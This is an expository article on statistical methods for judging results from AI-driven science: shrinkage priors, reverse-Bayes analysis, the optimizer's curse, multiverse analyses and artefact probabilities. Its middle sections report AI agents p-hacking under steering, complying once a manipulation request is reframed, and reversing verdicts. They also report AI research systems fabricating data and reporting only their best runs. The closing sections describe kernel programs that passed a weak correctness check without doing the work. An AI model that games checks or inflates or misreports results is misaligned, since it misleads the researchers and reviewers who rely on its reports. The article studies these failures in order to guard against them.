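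### Whether a new study belongs with the old ones

Researchers often object that a distribution from thousands of other trials has no bearing on theirs because nobody has tested this treatment in these patients before. They are denying exchangeability, which Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues define practically as the reviewer having no reason, before seeing the result, to expect this trial's statistical properties to differ from those of a trial picked at random from the database.

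Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected both main schools of statistics to object to the calculation. Frequentists may prefer to think of a trial as one of an endless series of identical trials, and Bayesians may want to use much more specific knowledge than a very broad average. They reply that they offer the calculation alongside other analyses, to help calibrate them. The Cochrane figure is a lower bound on the chance of success if a reviewer has further grounds for optimism, and an upper bound if the further information is discouraging.

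Van Zwet and Gelman argue that it is a mistake to think a unique study comes with no prior information. Knowing only that it is a life sciences study is informative, because most such studies find small effects. A reader who declines to use a prior, but takes a 95% confidence interval to have a 95% probability of containing the true effect, is implicitly using a flat prior. A flat prior makes an enormous effect as probable as a small one, which hardly anyone believes.

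This reply works against the claim that a study is too unusual for any prior. It works less well when there is a specific reason to think the study belongs in a different collection, and the remedy then is to use a prior from that collection. Van Zwet and Gelman estimated two such priors, each a mixture of two components. From 86 psychology replications, they estimated that 57% of the mixture has a spread of 0.7 and 43% a spread of 4.0. From 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, which are large and expensive, they estimated 48% with a spread of 2.1 and 52% with a spread of 3.6. A result that is just significant should be divided by 1.7 in psychology but only by 1.15 in phase 3 trials. For the odds ratio of 12, the psychology mixture gives 5.9 and the phase 3 mixture gives 8.7.

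A result from an AI-run laboratory is not a randomised trial, and van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues warn that their numbers don't transfer directly to other fields, though the general pattern should hold wherever signals are weak. No comparable collection of unselected results from AI-driven laboratories appears to exist. For such cases, van Zwet and Gelman suggest a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 on the signal-to-noise ratio. It shrinks estimates less than two standard errors from zero by about half and leaves very precise ones almost unchanged. They say there is nothing special about this choice, and a reviewer who uses it should describe it as a convention rather than something learned from data.

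Priors scaled by the standard error also have a practical drawback. If a team analyses 100 patients, then uses the result as the prior for 300 more, it gets a different estimate than if it had analysed all 400 at once. Reviewers should therefore combine all the data first and shrink the estimate once.

### Reverse-Bayes analysis

When people cannot agree on a prior, they can ask what prior would be needed to reject the result. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) retells his example of extrasensory perception, in which a person guesses random digits from 0 to 9. Each correct guess is ten times more probable if the person can perceive the digits, so three correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Anyone whose prior odds of extrasensory perception were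 below 1 in 1,000 can still think chance is the better explanation. After twenty correct guesses, they would need prior odds below 1 in 10²⁰ to think so, which is hard to defend.

In *Beyond 'significance'* (2018), Robert Matthews applies the same reasoning to effect sizes. He imagines a fair-minded sceptic who thinks zero is the most likely effect size but accepts that there could be an effect. The sceptic's prior is a normal curve centred on zero. Matthews then finds the spread of this prior at which the 95% posterior interval just touches zero.

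The shrinkage formula supplies the answer. Dividing the posterior mean by the posterior standard deviation gives z × √(share kept). The result stops being convincing when this falls to 1.96, which happens when the share kept is (1.96/z)². For the odds ratio of 12, that is (1.96/2.58)² = 0.577. A share of 0.577 requires

τ = s × √(0.577/0.423) = 0.963 × 1.168 = 1.13

A prior with that spread puts 95% of true odds ratios between 0.11 and 9.1. A sceptic with a narrower prior may remain unconvinced that the drug works. Someone who thinks odds ratios above 9.1 are reasonably common in this field should accept that it does. They now disagree about how often such drugs have effects that large, which people can look up. The retested median of 4.2 favours the sceptic.

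A strong result is much harder for a sceptic to dismiss. Held and colleagues analysed the RECOVERY trial of corticosteroids in patients hospitalised with COVID-19, which found that the drugs cut the odds of death by about 41%. The corresponding range of odds ratios is 0.84 to 1.19, so to remain unconvinced, a sceptic has to argue that such treatments are unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than 16%.

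When a claim has no precedent to look up, Matthews compares the range with the estimate itself. If the estimate lies outside the range, the result is "intrinsically credible", meaning that it is credible without outside support. This happens when the p-value is at most 0.013. The trial's odds ratio of 12 lies outside the range of 0.11 to 9.1, so the trial passes. *The assessment of intrinsic credibility and a new argument for p < 0.005* proposes a stricter test that also allows for random error in the estimate, and the trial fails it. Matthews warns against dismissing a finding for missing even the looser threshold, because supporting evidence may come later.

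Working backwards makes the sceptic's prior public, so a sceptic who needs an absurd one has to defend it. This partly answers the complaint, which Held and colleagues acknowledge, that the method lets people choose whatever prior gives the answer they want. A more serious limitation is that the sceptic's prior is normal, with the thin tails that made Clemente's estimate worse. A sceptic with a heavy-tailed prior would be convinced sooner when the evidence is very strong.

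*The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) extends the method to replications. It first finds the prior that makes the original result unconvincing, then compares how well that prior and the original result predicted the new data. A replication succeeds if the original result predicted the data clearly better, so a second study that reaches significance with a tiny effect may not count as a success.

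Matthews's calculation concerns whether an effect exists, but a funder often cares whether it is big enough to be worth paying for. The same algebra works with a different target. Suppose the drug is worth developing only if it at least doubles the odds of recovery. The log of 2 is 0.693, which is 27.9% of 2.485, so the question is which prior keeps exactly that share:

τ = 0.963 × √(0.279/0.721) = 0.60

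With that spread, 95% of true odds ratios lie between 0.31 and 3.2. A funder who thinks effects in the field are usually smaller than this spread implies should expect less than a doubling, despite the reported twelvefold figure. A funder who knows of several confirmed odds ratios of 4 or 5 for similar drugs has good reason to expect more.

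## Correcting for how much was tried

The shrinkage calculation assumes that researchers chose one comparison in advance and would have reported it whatever the outcome. In AI-driven discovery, the published result is often the best of many candidates or of many analyses of one dataset. Both kinds of search inflate the published effect, but they need different corrections because each candidate has its own true effect, while different analyses of one question usually concern the same effect.

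### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is the winner's curse applied to a choice between options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. A 2026 post with the same title on Andrew Gelman's blog stresses that picking the top option may still be the right decision, though it is a mistake to believe its estimate.

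If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85 purely by luck. Luck matters less when the options really differ, but its effect shrinks slowly as the differences grow. Smith and Winkler at first underestimated this effect because of an error in their simulation, which a consultant later found. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value, from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard error apart. At two standard errors apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is 0.21.

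AI searches involve far more than three options. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 additives that might raise the yield of a chemical reaction, and a laboratory measures each one once. On the scale of natural logarithms, the true effects follow a normal curve centred on zero with a spread of 0.2, so about two-thirds of the additives change the yield by a factor of 1.22 or less in either direction. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The readings therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.539. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the centre:

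best reading = 3.24 × 0.539 = 1.75, which is 5.7-fold

The shrinkage formula keeps 0.04/(0.04 + 0.25) = 0.138 of that:

true effect of the winner = 0.138 × 1.75 = 0.24, which is 1.3-fold

The laboratory would announce a nearly sixfold improvement from an additive that raises the yield by about a quarter. Testing more additives widens the gap. With a million additives, the highest reading would be about 14-fold, while the true effect of that additive would be about 1.4-fold.

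However, a normal curve with a spread of 0.2 gives a breakthrough almost no chance. Suppose one additive in a hundred comes from a wider distribution, with a spread of 1.0. The best of the 1,000 readings is then typically about 7.4-fold. To interpret it, the reviewer weights the two distributions by how well each fits the reading, as in the calculation with the four Cochrane curves. The estimates below are averages on the logarithmic scale, converted back.

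| Best reading | Estimated true effect, ordinary additives only | Chance that the winner is one of the rare additives | Estimated true effect, allowing for rare additives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.2-fold | 6% | 1.3-fold |
| 5.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 21% | 1.6-fold |
| 7.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 49% | 2.5-fold |
| 12-fold | 1.4-fold | 95% | 6.7-fold |
| 20-fold | 1.5-fold | over 99% | 11-fold |

If breakthroughs are possible, a larger reading can be more believable than a smaller one. A winner that reads 4-fold is almost certainly an ordinary additive whose result was inflated by luck, while one that reads 12-fold is almost certainly exceptional. At 7.4-fold, the odds are about even between an ordinary additive with a true effect of about 1.3-fold and a rare one with a true effect of about 5-fold. The reviewer should report both possibilities, because the average of 2.5-fold describes neither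 well.

These figures depend heavily on how common the rare additives are. If they make up one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the chance that a 12-fold winner is one of them drops from 95% to 15%. An enthusiast and a sceptic may disagree about a 12-fold result because they assume different frequencies.

The number of candidates tried doesn't determine the size of the final claim. OpenAI's cloning project tried 57 conditions and reported a 79-fold gain, although many of its top reactions had shown smaller effects when retested. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks tried about 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins and reported a 40% cut in cost. If their measurements had been as noisy as those of the invented additives, luck alone could have made the best of 36,000 equally good mixtures look about eight times better than the rest.

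A modest gain from a huge search still needs checking. On the log scale, a 40% cut in cost is an improvement of 0.50, and the best of 36,000 equally good mixtures would, by chance, measure about 4.2 standard errors above its true value. If the team had measured each mixture once and reported the best, an error of about 12% per measurement would have been enough to produce the whole gain. But measurement error doesn't affect ingredient prices, which by the earlier estimate account for about half of the saving. A referee should ask whether the protein yield used to calculate the final figure comes from the search or from repeat measurements made afterwards.

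### Whether a Bayesian needs a further correction

The estimates in the table depend on the reading and the prior, but not on the number of additives tested. For a 12-fold reading, the estimated true effect is the same whether the laboratory tested one additive or picked the best of 1,000. This seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, and statisticians disagree about whether the estimates need a correction for selection. Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, usually want one. Many Bayesians reply that a correct prior already accounts for selection.

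The Bayesian argument is sound if the reviewer knows the prior and the additives' effects and errors are independent. The other 999 readings then contain no information about this additive, and knowing that it won adds nothing to the readings, because the win follows from them. If all the additives are ordinary, a 5.7-fold reading gives a 95% posterior interval of about 0.9-fold to 1.8-fold, which is as reliable for a winner as for any other additive. The usual confidence interval, which ignores the prior, runs from 2.1-fold to 15-fold and has about a 1 in 400 chance of containing the true effect.

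The argument rarely helps a reviewer who sees only the winner, because most of the information about the prior is in the losing readings. If the reviewer wrongly guesses that the additives' true effects have a spread of 1.0, the estimate for a 5.7-fold reading is 4.0-fold instead of 1.3-fold. With the full set of readings, the reviewer could correct this by subtracting the noise variance of 0.25 from the readings' variance of about 0.29. That leaves 0.04, which gives the correct spread of 0.2. Knowing just the number of additives would also help. If the true spread were 1.0, the best of 1,000 should read about 37-fold, so the reviewer could tell from a 5.7-fold winner that the guess was much too wide.

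Even a perfect prior is not enough when the search consists of repeated attempts to measure one effect. Suppose a laboratory measures a useless additive 20 times, with the same noise as before, and reports only the highest reading. On average that reading will be 1.87 standard errors too high, which looks like a 2.5-fold improvement. A Bayesian reviewer has to use the likelihood for the highest of 20 readings, which differs from the likelihood for a single reading. A search over analyses of the same data is similar, but the inflation is usually smaller because the analyses share much of their random error. However, some analyses also differ for reasons other than chance.

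### One dataset, many analyses

Human experts often disagree about what a dataset shows. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. AI agents, here language models that write and run their own code, disagree in much the same way, but each additional analysis costs only a few dollars.

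In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same instructions and ten years of trading records for a large American share fund. All 150 found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed. But when asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found that it grew by about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found that it fell by about 5%. Both answers can be right, because the value of each share also changed. Nobody had pushed the agents toward either answer, so someone who wanted one of them could have got it by running a few agents and choosing among their results.

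Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than it appears. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running one Anthropic model chose the same type of measure, and 87% of the 100 running another chose a different one. Ten matching answers from one model may therefore all result from the same tendency in that model. Written criticism from AI reviewers hardly changed the spread of estimates. When the agents saw the five top-rated papers, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on a measure, but Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation.

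People can also steer agents deliberately. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents opposite goals and data from the same American health survey. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression. It reported a questionnaire score 0.045 points lower per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The other had to find no link, and reported a score 0.0005 points higher per 1 nmol/L (−0.0050 to 0.0060).

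Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, but the conflict largely disappears when both results use the same unit. The second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060 per 10 nmol/L, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis that was too imprecise to detect the effect the first agent reported, with an interval more than twice as wide. Reviewers should be as wary of a convenient finding of "no evidence" as they are of a convenient discovery.

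Bertran and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs using four language models and three datasets. They specified in advance which quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree by answering different questions. Agents openly encouraged to p-hack (to try analyses until one gives the desired result) supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected 57% of the p-hacking runs and 21% of the sceptical ones, but the runs that passed still showed the effect of the steering.

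Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect in that experiment. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could be enough to shift an agent's results. They gave each agent a short paragraph of opinion and asked for a rigorous analysis. Every agent fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the results of agents with opposing beliefs was 72% of the gap between those of human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap between the agents remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to people's attitudes.

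The amount of searching probably explains the difference between the two studies. Miao and colleagues' opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they explored further, and again when they chose what to report. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to try 100 models, so an agent's belief had fewer chances to influence its choice.

A reader of the final report would not have seen much of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of Miao and colleagues' 160 reported analyses. Human experts examined 40 of the analyses, three experts to each, and a majority passed 31. A referee can therefore approve every step of an analysis without knowing that the agent picked it from a hundred because of its result.

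### When agents refuse to inflate a result

Some language models refuse when asked to manipulate an analysis, which offers partial protection. Asher and colleagues (2026) tested this in 640 sessions with two coding agents, using data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried one specification (a complete set of analytical choices) after another and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger when the study design left more choices open. A reviewer should therefore worry more about an observational study with many possible measures than about a trial with one outcome fixed beforehand.

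Other tests also found that refusals were unreliable. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for analyses that favoured a hypothesis barely changed its estimates but reversed its verdicts. Among runs that stated no rule for reaching a verdict, at least 10 of 12 declared support when asked for favourable analyses, compared with 2 of 9 under ordinary instructions. A reviewer can guard against such reversals by reading the estimate and its interval before the conclusion.

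Pressure to find fault can make an AI system dismiss a real effect. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of invented results and varied the request, collecting 480 responses. When they told it to look only for weaknesses, it misjudged a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. With a neutral request, it made no such mistake in 30 responses. Another language model scored the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. A referee who asks an AI system only for a paper's faults will probably get a hostile report whether or not the finding is true.

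AI systems also rarely suggest that an effect might be absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from scientists' papers. The scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction of no effect, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, no model did. Since people seldom propose null hypotheses either, this makes little difference to the overall mix of research. But a reviewer can't count on an AI system to test the possibility of no effect, and may have to request that test.

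### Remedies

A reviewer should first request the full list of attempts, including failed runs and abandoned analyses. People rarely keep such a list, but software can record everything an agent does, so a team that used agents has little excuse for not having one. The final paper is a poor substitute. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues needed a lot of detective work to discover that two well-known AI research systems had made up data and reported only the best of several runs, according to Library Learning Space.

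When a search tests many candidates, a reviewer can use the Bonferroni correction as a quick check, multiplying the p-value by the number of candidates tested. The 5.7-fold additive has a p-value of 0.0005, which would be strong evidence from a single test, but correcting for 1,000 candidates raises it to 0.5. A 12-fold reading would still be strong evidence, with a corrected p-value of 0.0007. The correction helps establish whether there is an effect but doesn't adjust its estimated size. It is also too strict when analyses largely repeat one another.

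Miao and colleagues propose a different measure for searches over analyses, the m-value. It is the probability that an analysis drawn at random from the sound ones would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

To estimate it for the immigration question, they spent about $100 having agents with opposing and neutral beliefs generate thousands of analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. The central 95% of results covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than random sampling did. Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had chosen their analyses at random.

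A low m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong, because an expert who avoids a common mistake will also get an unusual result. The distribution depends on the agents and prompts that generated it, though two different agent systems classified 93% of the human results the same way. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), another post on Gelman's blog, questions what anyone should conclude from such a "glorified robustness analysis". A low m-value should at least prompt the reviewer to ask the team why it chose that analysis and whether it did so before seeing the results.

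Testing the winner on data that played no part in selecting it can remove the luck from the estimate. In the example with ordinary additives only, a fresh measurement of the 5.7-fold winner would average 1.3-fold, three standard errors lower, so a single repeat would usually show that the original figure was exaggerated. A team would need about 34 repeats to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result for the remaining 1.3-fold gain, so one that stops after a single disappointing repeat may abandon a small but real improvement.

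With existing data, researchers can set part of it aside before the agent starts and test the chosen analysis on that part once. If the analysis fails and they revise and retest it, the reserved data have become part of the search. The agent must also be unable to open the file containing the reserved data. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents could read one another's reports until the researchers isolated them. But reserved data do not correct for a convenient choice of measure. If trading volume rises in dollars and falls in shares, it will probably do so in both parts of the data, and only the list of attempts will show that the team could have chosen either measure.

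Fa and Culjak recommend that researchers also use agents to try to break each claim, since attempting a refutation now takes no more work than producing a supporting analysis. Balani and Panda's model readily dismissed a real effect, so the reviewer should request specific tests whose results people can check, such as dropping one hospital's patients or changing the outcome measure, and disregard the agent's overall verdict.

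A reviewer who has readings for all the candidates can also estimate their effects jointly. The reviewer estimates the spread of the prior from the readings, then uses the shrinkage formula to adjust every candidate, not only the winner. Smith and Winkler used this approach, called hierarchical Bayes, as did Gelman and two colleagues independently a year later. The adjustment can change which candidate looks best. Suppose one additive shows a 6-fold effect after a single measurement, with noise of 0.5, and another shows a 3-fold effect after 25 measurements, which reduce the noise to 0.1. With a prior spread of 0.2, the estimates are 1.3-fold for the first and 2.4-fold for the second, so the laboratory should pursue the second.

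Joint estimation requires an accurate figure for the noise, which the laboratory can get by measuring some candidates several times. If the laboratory uses 0.45 when the noise is really 0.5, the estimated spread rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the estimate for the 5.7-fold additive rises from 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold. The method also assumes the candidates come from one population. In a closed loop, the AI system bases later candidates on earlier winners, so a reviewer should estimate the spread separately for each round.

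## Weighing the chance that the result is an error

Shrinkage and corrections for searching deal only with luck. Faults in measurement, data, code or conduct can often produce an effect too large for luck to explain, so ruling out luck doesn't show that the effect is real. A reported effect that comes from such a fault is called an artefact. For some claims, the more extreme the result, the more likely it is to be an artefact rather than a discovery.

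### Mrs Stewart's telepathy scores

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained how this happens in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). In the 1940s the British mathematician Samuel Soal tested whether Gloria Stewart could guess by telepathy which of five cards another person had in mind. Someone without telepathy should be right one time in five, which over 37,100 guesses gives 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77, but Soal reported 9,410.

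Stewart's reported success rate was only 25.4%, but that is 25.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts. If she could guess correctly 25.4% of the time, the reported score would be about 10¹³⁶ times more probable than if she were guessing blindly. Jaynes put his own prior odds for telepathy at about 1 in 10¹⁰. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, multiplying the two numbers would give posterior odds of about 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favour of telepathy, and Jaynes would have had to believe in it.

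He did not, because they are not the only possibilities. Somebody may have made mistakes in the records, Stewart may have used a hidden mirror, or Soal may have left out her bad days or invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent ones. With more than two explanations, Bayes' theorem gives

posterior = (prior × chance of producing the report) / (the sum of these products over all explanations)

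Suppose the prior probability of deception is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), and deception would produce such a score as readily as real telepathy would. The posterior odds of telepathy against deception are then 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³, or one to ten million. The factor of 10¹³⁶ does not affect these odds, because telepathy and deception both explain the score better than chance does by that same factor.

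More data of the same kind would not have helped. If Soal had reported another 37,100 guesses with the same success rate, the case against chance would have grown to about 10²⁷², but the odds of telepathy against deception would not have changed. Jaynes concludes that people who report a marvel will not persuade scientists until they lower the reader's total prior probability of deception below that of the marvel.

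In this case the explanation was deception. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* comes from the Society for Psychical Research, which once elected Soal its president and had no wish to find him a fraud. It reports that an investigator named Markwick examined the surviving records and concluded that most of Stewart's score sheets were later copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the few original sheets, some of the digits that produced correct guesses differed from the rest in ink or alignment. No analysis of the total score could have revealed this evidence.

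Jaynes admits that his calculation is simple and that it treats every guess as independent, for example. He says a better model would change the numbers but not the conclusion.

### Twyman's law

Data analysts have a rule of thumb for the same problem, named after the market researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". If a company's user count doubles overnight, the most likely cause is a bug in the logging software, because real changes of that size are much rarer than bugs.

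At Microsoft and Airbnb, Ronny Kohavi ran online experiments that randomly showed each visitor one of two versions of a web page. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (2023), he recalls invoking Twyman's law many times and finding a fault that invalidated the result in "probably 9 out of 10" cases. That figure is from memory and covers only results that already looked suspicious to him. It also comes from a field where real effects are small. In tens of thousands of experiments, Kohavi has very rarely seen an important measure improve by more than 10%. His textbook with two colleagues has a chapter on the law, *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020).

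The large effect in a published test that Kohavi criticises could be due to luck, an error or a real discovery. The software company Optimizely changed the words on a button from "Get started" to "Watch a demo", and the share of visitors who clicked rose from 0.91% to 1.59%, an increase of 75%. Each version had about 22,000 visitors. The published p-value was 0.02, and Kohavi suspects the winner's curse. He calculates that if the true increase were 5%, a test of this size would reach significance only 7.3% of the time, and the significant results would show an average increase of 23%.

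But the published figures imply about 202 clicks on the old button and 352 on the new one, a difference of 6.4 standard errors, or a p-value of about one in five billion. The counts and the p-value of 0.02 can't both be right. If the counts are right, the difference is unlikely to be luck, which leaves a real effect or a fault. A real effect is possible, since watching a demo commits the visitor to less, and Kohavi grants that clicks on a single button can change more than a company's main measures. However, the mismatch shows that somebody made a mistake, and Optimizely was still using the old button when Kohavi visited the site.

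### Three explanations for a 50-fold gain

Suppose an AI-run laboratory reports that a new procedure raises a yield 50-fold. A reviewer can do Jaynes's calculation with three explanations: the procedure has a modest effect that luck inflated, it has a very large effect, or the figure is an artefact. The numbers below are invented but defensible for many laboratory fields.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of producing a report of about 50-fold | Product | Posterior |
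|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest effect, inflated by luck | 0.949 | 0.000001 | 0.00000095 | 0.2% |
| Real large effect | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 17% |
| Artefact | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 83% |

Before the report, the reviewer thought a real large effect 50 times less likely than an artefact. But a real large effect is ten times more likely than an artefact to give a figure near 50, because faults can produce many different numbers, most of them far from 50. The report therefore cuts the odds favouring an artefact over a real large effect from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1. It also raises the probability of a real large effect from 0.1% to 17%. The report is good evidence for the discovery, but not enough to make it more likely than an artefact.

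If the result is an artefact, it is little evidence about the true effect, which is then probably as modest as the reviewer expected before reading the report. An 83% chance of an artefact therefore does not mean an 83% chance that the procedure is useless.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them drive the answer. Where a prior changes, the modest effect takes up the difference.

| Change | Modest effect and luck | Real large effect | Artefact |
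|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 17% | 83% |
| Prior for a real large effect is 0.01 | 0.1% | 67% | 33% |
| Prior for a real large effect is 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |
| Prior for an artefact is 0.01 | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Prior for an artefact is 0.20 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| Luck is 100 times more likely to produce the report | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Luck is a million times less likely to produce it | 0% | 17% | 83% |

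Researchers who report striking results tend to overlook the last row. The answer stays the same even when the result is made a million times harder to explain by luck, for example by running many more samples through the same faulty instrument. The answer depends almost entirely on how common breakthroughs and faults are in the field, and on how likely each is to produce such a number. Reviewers whose estimates of how common breakthroughs are differ by a factor of ten can reach 17% or 67% from the same report, so they should state a range. They can narrow it by looking for a check that a real effect would pass and an artefact would fail.

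The prior for an artefact should cover every fault the reviewer can think of, plus some allowance for faults they haven't thought of. Jaynes thought he could list about a hundred ways in which the telepathy data might have gone wrong. Ten faults with a probability of 0.5% each add up to the 5% used here, although none looks likely alone. The prior for a real large effect should be small but never zero, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

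### When a larger report should lower belief

Whether a 500-fold gain is more believable than a 50-fold one depends on how fast real effects and artefacts each become rarer as the reported gain grows. The next table uses the priors from the first example, and the chances are again invented.

| Reported gain | Chance if modest | Chance if real and large | Chance if artefact | Posterior for a real large effect | Posterior for an artefact |
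|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3% | 13% |
| 50-fold | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 17% | 83% |
| 500-fold | practically 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

As a reported effect gets larger, belief that it is real should first rise and then fall. At 5-fold, the main rival explanation is luck, with a posterior of 84%. A 50-fold report rules out luck, which makes both a real effect and an artefact more probable. A 500-fold report can't gain any more from ruling out luck, and it should be believed less than a 50-fold one. Real 500-fold gains are much rarer than real 50-fold gains, while a program that skips most of its work, or a baseline that is accidentally close to zero, can produce either figure almost equally easily.

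A larger reported effect should not lower belief that the effect is real if real effects in the field vary in size as widely as errors do. If both become rarer at the same rate between 50-fold and 500-fold, the posterior for a real large effect stays at 17%. And if the plausible faults can produce only small errors, a larger report should raise belief. Careless pipetting might double a yield, but it is very unlikely to produce a 500-fold increase. If the chance of a 500-fold artefact were 0.00001 instead of 0.005, the posterior for a real effect would be 67%. The reviewer therefore has to ask how large an error each possible fault could cause. A heavy-tailed prior covers only the spread of real effects, so the calculation needs a separate term for artefacts.

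This reasoning once led people to doubt Jaynes himself. In the 1980s he and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for measuring frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to study molecules. Its resolution was orders of magnitude better than that of the usual method. Jaynes believed people would have accepted a claimed improvement of 50% at once. Faced with a far larger one, they found it easier to believe that he and Bretthorst were charlatans than that any method could be so good. He later thought it had been foolish to mention the size of the gain at the outset.

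Jaynes himself said the doubters' reasoning was sound, though their conclusion was wrong. He and Bretthorst won the doubters over by giving away the computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on data they chose themselves. Soal, by contrast, generally refused to let other experimenters test his best-known subject, Basil Shackleton. When a psychologist asked for one of the score sheets, Soal said he had lost the records on a train. A reviewer can learn a lot about an incredible result from whether its authors let doubters choose how to test it.

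### Programs that fooled their tests

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system in which language models rewrite kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave a median speed-up of only 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the new program was at least as fast as PyTorch, though it reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

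Those few should have aroused suspicion, because specialists have tuned common operations for years, and a genuine 50-fold gain would mean that the standard program had been wasting 98% of its time. Within four days, outsiders who examined the programs had shown that some of the results were bogus. The automatic correctness check was too weak, and programs had passed it without properly doing the work. Sakana admitted this and apologised to its readers, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

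The company's researchers then investigated how much such faults matter in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs that passed the old check had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The largest figures were the least trustworthy, but a reader who dismissed the whole project would have missed a useful speed-up of about 50%.

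The tasks came from KernelBench, a test set that Stanford researchers had published. Its makers later recommended comparing every claimed speed with what the chip can physically do. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example, the multiplication of two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100 chip. The job takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second:

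137 billion / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 milliseconds

The arithmetic takes at least about 0.138 milliseconds, and moving the numbers in and out of memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the minimum running time is the larger figure, and any program that appears to finish sooner has not done all the work. If the existing program takes 0.20 milliseconds, no replacement that does the same arithmetic can be more than 1.45 times as fast. A reviewer can therefore reject a claimed 50-fold speedup without reading the code. In the three-way calculation, the chance that a real effect produced the report is then zero.

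Other fields also have maximum possible results. A chemical reaction can't yield more than 100% of what its ingredients allow, and a drug can't cure more patients than were ill.

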